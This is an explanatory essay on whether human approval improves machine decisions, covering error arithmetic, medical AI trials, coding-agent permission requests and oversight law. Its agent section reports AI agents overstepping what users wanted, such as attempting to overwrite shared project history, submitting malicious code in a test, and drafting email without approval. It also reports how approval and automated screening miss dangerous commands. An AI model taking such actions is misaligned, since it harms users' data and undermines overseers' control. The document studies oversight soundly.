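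| Machine's errors per 1,000 proposals | Errors the approver misses | Errors the approver adds | Total after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 38 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 20.5 |

This approver cuts the errors of a poor machine by about a third but more than doubles the errors of a good one. Improving the machine further hardly helps, because the approver still adds about 20 errors per 1,000 proposals.

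The students in Skitka's flight experiment corrected about 47% of their automated aid's mistakes and spoiled about 6% of its correct responses. At those rates, they would reduce errors only if the aid was wrong on more than about 11% of events. It was wrong on 12%, so the students improved on it only slightly. If it had been wrong on 5%, the same students would have added more errors than they removed.

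But they might not have behaved the same way with a better aid. People report a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so d may fall as e falls. If the approver in the table caught only 20% of wrong proposals and still spoiled 2% of right ones, the threshold would rise from 3.8% to 9.1%. However, a person who expects few errors may also reject fewer right proposals, and if f fell in proportion, to 0.8%, the threshold would stay at 3.8%. An approver who accepts everything unread has a d and an f of zero, and adds only delay. A company that measures d and f on an unreliable early version of a machine should therefore measure them again once it improves.

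### When one error outweighs many

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. To allow for differences, let H be the harm from a wrong proposal that goes through, R the harm from a right proposal that the approver spoils, and k the average cost of making each proposal wait, including the approver's time. Review is worthwhile if:

e × d × H > (1 − e) × f × R + k

Suppose a payment program makes errors 1% of the time. A wrong payment loses £10,000, blocking a right one costs £200, and each review costs £5. With the same approver, review prevents an average loss of £50 per payment and costs about £9, so it is well worth having even though it raises the number of errors from 10 to 25 per 1,000. If a wrong payment lost only £500, review would prevent an average loss of £2.50 per payment and still cost about £9.

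The cost of waiting can also decide the matter by itself, as it does for aircraft on a collision course.

In 1983, Stanislav Petrov was an officer in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, responsible for alerting the leadership if the data supported launching a nuclear weapon. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) describes how he received false alarms of an imminent nuclear attack. He understood the limits of the machine's analysis and concluded that it had malfunctioned, which may have prevented a nuclear disaster.

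Imagine that a nuclear early-warning system reports correctly on 9,999 nights and gives a false alarm on one. The officer on duty catches the false alarm but needlessly questions 2% of the correct reports. By a simple count, the officer has replaced one error with about 200. But the officer is worth having if each needless question wastes an hour of a technician's time and the false alarm could have started a nuclear war.

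A designer could defend almost any approval step in this way by imagining a terrible enough error. The argument works only if the approver has a reasonable chance of catching that error, and a single success can't show how large the chance is, since another officer might have passed the alarm on. Rejecting a correct warning could also be catastrophic, because it would leave a country unprepared for a real attack. Petrov had 30 minutes to decide. The Carnegie Council essay argues that people can rarely step in as Petrov did with today's automated systems, many of which make decisions in milliseconds.

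### People, AI and both together

Few studies report detection and false rejection rates, but many compare the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. This comparison shows whether adding a person made the AI's results better or worse.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an approver would. Because the experiments used different scores, the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

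| Experiments | Person and AI together, compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| All | The person alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | The better of the two alone | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as text or an image | The better of the two alone | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| Person better than AI | The person alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | The AI alone | −0.54 |

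The last row is the most relevant to approval. Giving a person the final decision usually lost some of the AI's advantage when the AI was better at the task, but the two together outperformed either alone when the person was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which adding people to an AI increased errors on one task and reduced them on another. Both tasks had the same design and the same pool of participants, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each, so its accuracy can't explain the difference. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. When it was to identify birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. To cut the error rate on birds from the AI's 27% to 10%, people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. With the hotel reviews, they overturned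 more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

Results varied greatly between the experiments behind these averages, and the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. Comparing the combination with the better of the person or the AI alone also sets a demanding standard, because a manager may not know in advance which will do better. A person in the loop can also be useful without improving accuracy. Chiodo and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more willing to use AI when a human is in the loop, even though accuracy may fall. A slightly less accurate system may therefore do more good if people would refuse to use the more accurate one.

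Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments may explain this.

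AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, with little human involvement. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain. But the main result matches that of the 2024 analysis, which people did by hand, and individual studies have found the same thing. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), for example, 233 people checked facts with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and the people were right 66% of the time.

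### Doctors with language models

In one medical study, GPT-4 scored higher alone than physicians did when using it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The typical score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

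The physicians may not have seen the right answer, because they had to decide what to ask the chatbot and many had rarely used one. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they gave it the whole case with instructions they had refined beforehand. Goh and colleagues also warn against using the result to argue for diagnosis without doctors. Clinicians had already questioned and examined the patients and selected the relevant facts for the written cases.

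A later trial suggests that much of the problem was how physicians used the chatbot. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians the same set of cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's, and point out disagreements. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% before any help from AI. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its abstract. Both groups of physicians scored lower than the AI alone, but not significantly lower.

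Among physicians who gave their own opinion first, seeing the AI's answer improved the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Based on the transcripts, however, the physician's answer appears to have influenced the AI's analysis, even though the AI was instructed to analyse the case separately. An approver who reveals an opinion before the AI analyses the case may therefore mistake its agreement for independent confirmation.

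Language models can also help with decisions about treatment. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 physicians worked through five cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the physicians who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. People who know less may gain far more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without one.

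All these trials used written cases, but *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The software read clinicians' notes as they worked and showed a red alert if a decision appeared wrong or harmful. Clinicians with the software kept better records and wrote more appropriate treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for about 2% of patients in both groups. Because failures were rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

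Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses clinically unjustified. Even if that includes the responses to all 82 other alerts, at least 634 unjustified responses were to sound advice. The software was checking the clinicians, as drug alerts do, so these figures don't give a false rejection rate for an approval step, but they show that people with the final decision can disregard much good advice.

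### Why good advice did not help radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why people fail to benefit from accurate advice. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with only the image and sometimes also with the AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the radiologists' assessments with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

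The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, which improved their accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy. The AI had no access to that history, so the radiologists had useful information to add.

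Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight. This mistake alone would have wasted some of the AI's benefit without making any radiologist less accurate. But the radiologists also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

Counting the same evidence twice can turn a right decision into a wrong one. Suppose that 4% of patients have a disease and that a certain shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in those who do. A patient with the shadow then has about a 14% chance of having the disease. If the AI raises its estimate because of the same shadow, that estimate gives the radiologist no new information. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence counts the shadow twice and puts the chance at 40%. If missing the disease does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the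 radiologist should report it only when the chance is above 20%, so counting the shadow twice leads the radiologist to report the disease when they shouldn't.

The researchers then used their results to find the best way to handle each patient, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, it was best to leave the decision either to the AI or to a radiologist who had not seen the AI's estimate. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own evidence, a radiologist with AI help would have been the best choice for many more patients, so better training might change the result.

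### Success in breast screening

Sweden's MASAI trial, which found more cancers with less reading work, used a different approach. The AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists, the usual number, read the mammograms that scored 10, and only one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on the image.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the detection rate rose without an increase in false alarms.

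The group screened with AI support had somewhat fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, and fewer that were invasive, large or of an aggressive type, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference in the total could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

Some of the extra cancers that the AI group's radiologists found might never have caused harm, and finding those raises the detection rate without helping anyone. Even if the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings had stayed the same, the extra cancers found at screening would have raised the detection rate to about 78%. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or this kind of overdiagnosis.

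MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do better than radiologists without it, but not whether they do better than AI alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, while AI alone found 2% fewer. Adding a radiologist to the AI therefore seems to have raised detection by about 6%, although the margins of error overlap and this comparison leaves out false alarms.

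### Sending people only some of the cases

In MASAI, a second radiologist read only the mammograms that the scoring rule rated most likely to show cancer. Selective referral goes further by letting the machine decide some cases alone and refer only those that a person is likely to handle better.

Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its confidence is high on 800 cases, of which 8 are wrong, and low on the other 200, of which 42 are wrong. An approver again catches half of the errors and changes 2% of the right answers to wrong ones.

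| Cases a person reviews | Errors in the 800 confident cases | Errors in the 200 uncertain cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| The 200 uncertain cases | 8 | 24 | 32 |

Reviewing every case reduces errors a little, but reviewing only the uncertain cases reduces them three times as much with a fifth of the work, because the machine's error rate is above the approver's threshold in those cases and below it in the rest. Errors also make up a larger share of the cases the approver sees, which may make them easier to notice. In German breast screening, by contrast, radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

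*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested ways of dividing fact-checking between people and AI. People made less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction, and they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and send uncertain cases to people, who could also see its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases this way, and showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

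CoDoC, a medical system that researchers at Google described in 2023, learns which cases to refer to a clinician. It checks the AI's scores and the clinicians' opinions against the correct diagnoses in past cases to estimate at which scores a clinician tends to do better. On a set of old British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by about a quarter without missing more cancers. This result was calculated from existing records, so it doesn't show how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them.

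In some narrow tasks, a program can give results without human review. Sánchez describes a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye damage and no specialist checked its results. It correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it. A positive result would normally send a patient to an eye specialist, so a person still examines the patients most likely to need treatment.

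Selective referral can fail if the cases that are hard for the machine are also hard for people. If the approver in the example caught only 20% of the errors in the 200 uncertain cases and wrongly changed 10% of the correct answers, referral would raise the total from 50 errors to about 57. Designers therefore need to know how well people do on the cases referred to them, where they may do much worse than their average.

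The machine may also be wrong when it reports high confidence. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* is a retrospective study of mammograms from Norway's screening programme. The newer version of the AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of those diagnosed between screenings. The older version did about as badly on this second group. Some of these cancers may not have been visible at screening, and radiologists had missed the rest too. But if a clinic sent only the highest-scoring mammograms for extra reading, it would leave out more than half of the cancers in this group.

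New equipment or a different group of patients can make the machine's confidence less reliable. If the error rate among the 800 confident cases rose from 1% to 6%, 48 errors would go through unreviewed, while the cases sent to the approver might seem no different from before. People might notice the change if they also checked a random sample of the confident cases. A sample of 40 would contain 2.4 errors on average, up from 0.4 before the change. An approver who catches only half of the errors could need several samples to detect the problem.

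## Do approval requests keep AI agents safe?

Programmers often approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. A developer using Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requested actions are harmless, but a single bad command can delete a company's data or publish its secrets.

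### Asking about an action, a plan or a result

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that carries out the model's instructions. When the model proposes an action, such as running a command, the program checks it against a list of rules. If the rules call for approval, the program shows the action to the user and waits. The user can allow it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask about such actions again. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code at first asked for approval of every command and file change.

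Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the checkout page of an online shop. If the agent asks for approval before each action, the user sees every edit and test before it happens. If it asks for approval of its plan, the user sees one proposal at the start, such as changing how the shop calculates tax. If the user reviews only the result, they see the new code at the end.

Each of these checks can miss something. A command may look fine on its own even though the agent has misunderstood the fault, and an agent with a sensible plan may still run a careless command later. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can also delete data or read a file of passwords without leaving any trace in the finished code.

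Someone who waits for the result before checking an agent's work may have to trace an error back through most of the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to trace the first fault in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. Approving the plan would not have been enough, because 34 of the 95 faults began while the agents were carrying out a step.

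### How often do users say yes?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Its earlier figure, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was 93%. We can't conclude from these rates alone that users are careless, because so many of the requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. But people are more likely to have opinions about how to solve a problem than about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

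By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

Users also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps versus 5% for new users.

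Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. They are then on the loop rather than in it. They may notice more of what matters, because they no longer have to read every request. But half of the work steps lasted less than about 45 seconds, and a command that deletes files can finish before anyone reacts. Some products also make it hard to step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in only 20 of 30 products.

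Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and sought approval for an action in only 11%. Offering a choice is closer to what Chiodo and colleagues call a real question, because the user's answer changes what the agent does next.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

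Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of this group often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Developers were least careful about requests to use the internet or connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. Even for passwords and other sensitive files, where developers were most careful, 21% often did the same.

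Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, since those who approve freely may run into more problems, but it does suggest that warning people about the risks is not enough.

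Developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without reading them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the comparison gives people something concrete to check. The results are all self-reports from volunteers, many recruited through social media, so they may not hold for developers in general.

### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

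To measure this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated screening, a separate AI check that allows or blocks each action.

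The testers refused 143 of the commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. The screening blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also make it possible to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Screening blocked it | Screening allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the screening, 943 would have been blocked, only six more than with screening alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the screening blocked but only 5% of those it missed.

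Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Psychologists have found a similar decline in people who keep watch for long periods. But testers who approved everything quickly may have reached their fiftieth request sooner, which would make the decline look steeper than it was.

The trial probably understates how well people catch dangerous commands at work. The testers were not protecting their own code, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it published the results to explain why it was making automated screening the default. But the gap is very large. If programmers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

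Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those with automated screening. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm. It also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how common such harm is overall.

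### What approval has prevented

People do sometimes stop an agent from causing harm. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a shared program, and the human maintainer who decided which changes to accept rejected it. Maintainers normally review code as a separate task, whereas users get permission requests in the middle of other work. One rejection can't show how often reviewers catch harmful changes, but it shows that a reviewer with the authority to refuse can be the last barrier against one.

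Anthropic tested its automated screening on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Employees refused some of these actions, while others came to light only afterwards. The screening missed 17% of the cases, or about nine. Any employee who refused one of those nine prevented an action that the screening would have allowed.

Anthropic examined the misses and found that the screening had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up" a proposed set of changes, and it tried to overwrite the project's shared history. The screening has to infer from the conversation what the user meant by "clean up", which the user already knows. A user who reads the approval request therefore has an advantage that better screening can't entirely remove.

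### Checking an agent's work afterwards

A user who lets an agent finish before checking has fewer interruptions but more to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan, asks before doing anything irreversible, and records its steps with screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

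In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Participants noticed the estimate in three of those attempts but still did not reach the right answer. Many participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

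The second study tried three shorter summaries of the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a paragraph linked each claim to a screenshot, and a checklist showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited a sensible website without showing that it misread the page.

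For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and compared this new display with the original. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
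| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner but hardly improved their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, all three differences are uncertain. The checklist showed a green tick beside each requirement that was met by the agent's own assessment, even when that assessment was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand, and automatically generated ones might be less accurate.

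Longer work is harder still to check. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write. If an agent writes 2,000 lines an hour and a careful reviewer can read 400, every hour of the agent's work takes five hours to review. The reviewer must skim, rely on automatic tests or make the agent wait.

### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

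*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising agents gradually weakens the skills needed to supervise them. In its account, users have to pursue their own goals while tracking the agent's plan, judging each action and anticipating its effects. People facing many routine decisions tend to judge them quickly, by rules of thumb. For example, developers may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

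The paper then applies Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use, arguing that someone who learns a job with an agent's help may never acquire the knowledge needed to check the agent's work. It also warns that careless approvals could teach future agents that bad actions are acceptable, because developers commonly train AI systems on people's responses.

Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Wu and colleagues found that 83% of developers thought agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. The falling detection rate in Anthropic's trial is also consistent with it, although a decline within one session is a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill.

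The evidence for lasting harm is weaker. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and the colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting results on whether doctors lose any skill. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more often than new users do, which a simple decline in their ability to oversee it would not easily explain. They may have learned where it tends to go wrong. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and regularly test whether they could still find errors without help.

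The paper's proposed remedies include pausing at important points, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating overseers so that nobody does the job for too long. A company could test rotation by comparing how many planted errors fresh and tired reviewers catch.

### Restricting what an agent can do

One alternative to approval requests is to make dangerous actions impossible. A sandbox, for example, confines an agent to part of a computer and cuts it off from everything else. It works even when the user is tired or away, and the agent never has to wait for an answer. But Anthropic notes that someone has to configure the sandbox for each new tool, and that giving the agent access to the internet breaks the isolation. Blocking an agent from the company's database to prevent damage also prevents it from making repairs there.

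More flexible restrictions exist mainly in research. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own rules for agents. Twelve enforced the rules without relying on an AI model's judgement, so the same action always got the same answer. None fully combined this with rules that were both precise and easy to write. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner compared the designs but did not test how many harmful actions each would prevent.

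They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These mostly relied on either frequent approval requests or automated checks that users could barely see or control. When they chose the "Needs approval" setting in the Claude chatbot, it still created a draft email without asking. A draft does little harm, but a user who believes the system will always ask may not watch for unapproved actions.

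### Screening actions automatically

Claude Code's auto mode screens an agent's actions automatically, except those that can do little damage. The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without screening, since users can review and undo those edits. For other actions, a quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flags. If the second check also blocks the action, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over the approvals.

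The second check makes the system much less disruptive but lets a larger share of dangerous actions through. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5%, and the two together blocked 0.4%. On the 52 real cases of overreach, adding the second check raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

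Screening also saves time. Anthropic reports that, among businesses and teams that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more sets of code changes, though they may have been more active programmers already. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems, and says auto mode may be a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

### Asking only when it matters

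Approval and screening can also be combined through selective referral, in which the machine asks a person only about the actions it would otherwise block. Suppose 1,000 actions are screened and two of them are dangerous. If the agent asked about every action, the user would get 1,000 requests, only 0.2% of them for dangerous actions. At the error rates in Anthropic's tests, the screening would flag about four harmless actions and, on average, 1.7 dangerous ones. The user would then get about six requests, about 30% of them for dangerous actions.

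Users should catch more dangerous actions when these are less rare among the requests they review. Anthropic's trial did not test this, because its testers had to review a stream of routine requests. Users would also never see the dangerous actions that the screening missed.

Developers seem to want something similar. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted agents to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to stop when instructions were unclear. Some Magentic-UI users also wanted to suggest an alternative when it asked for approval, instead of only accepting or rejecting its proposal. For the user who asked Claude Code to "clean up" some changes, a useful request would explain that the next command overwrites the shared history and ask whether the user meant to do that.

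## Why do laws require a human, and what does the requirement achieve?

A programmer who tires of an AI agent's permission requests can switch them off, but a welfare office or hospital may be legally required to involve an official or a doctor in its decisions. Lawmakers hope this person will catch errors, but they also want someone to answer for the decision and listen to objections. The person can serve those last two purposes regardless of how often they are right, provided they have enough time, information and authority.

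### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants. Its rules on human oversight, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
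- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button

Most high-risk systems can meet these rules without an approval step, because a person on the loop can also watch a system and stop it. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have checked it separately. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this requirement where the law considers it disproportionate.

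*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on suppliers, neglects bias that comes from a system's design and the setting where people use it. For example, a supplier can warn reviewers about automation bias, but their employer decides how many cases they must finish in a day. Awareness may not help much, since reminders to check the machine made little difference in Skitka's experiments.

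These oversight duties do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them were due to start. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that suppliers and users of AI must already take measures to improve their staff's understanding of AI.

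Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has several exceptions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes European regulators who say that a "token gesture" of human involvement is not enough to avoid the rule. The UK's regulator says that a decision can count as automated even if a person has "rubber-stamped" it.

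In the United States, having a human reviewer can help exempt medical software from regulation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions for exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must use medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results. It must offer recommendations to a clinician and must not be meant to replace the clinician's judgement. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the software.

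To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how the software works, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests. The software should also point out any missing information about the patient. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. For example, the FDA intends to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts whether a patient will have heart trouble within the next 24 hours, but not against one that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from their weight, smoking and test results.

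The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, citing one 2004 paper by Cummings. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

The FDA's approach avoids relying on an approver who has no time to think. But as Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out in *Humans in the Loop*, it also lets makers of medical software avoid costly regulation by designing their products to keep a human in the loop. Software can qualify for the exemption if clinicians are able to review its advice, even if they don't. In the experiments on diagnosis, physicians often followed wrong advice even with the facts of the case in front of them.

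### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose a program recommends stopping a woman's housing benefit because her savings have risen above the limit. There are reasons to involve an official even if the official makes as many mistakes as the program.

One reason laws require a human is that somebody should be answerable for the decision. A court or a manager can ask an official to explain it, and can discipline them for ignoring the evidence. Nobody can discipline a program, and its maker may not know that the person affected exists.

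A person affected by an automated decision should also be able to contest it. Green notes that people often get no notice of such decisions and no real chance to inspect or challenge them. An official could hear the person's side and reopen the case. Twelve of the laws Green examined give people a right to this kind of human review.

Laws also require a human out of respect for the person the decision affects. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, and thought its decisions less fair and less trustworthy than a person's. The woman may therefore reasonably complain about how the office treated her even if its decision was correct.

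Finally, an official can consider circumstances that the program's designers did not foresee. The woman's savings may have risen because an insurer has just sent her money to repair her flooded kitchen. If the rules don't mention such payments, the program can't determine whether stopping her benefit would be fair. Reasonable officials might disagree about it too, so the formula for errors after review may not apply, because it works only when there is a right answer to compare each decision with.

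But giving officials more discretion makes their treatment of people less consistent. Green draws on Michael Lipsky's study of the judges, police officers, teachers and social workers who apply public policy to individuals. They are supposed to treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's situation, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Officials who are free to make exceptions can make them out of prejudice as well as kindness. Green cites experiments in which people showed racial bias in how they used an algorithm's advice.

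### Can people do what the policies assume?

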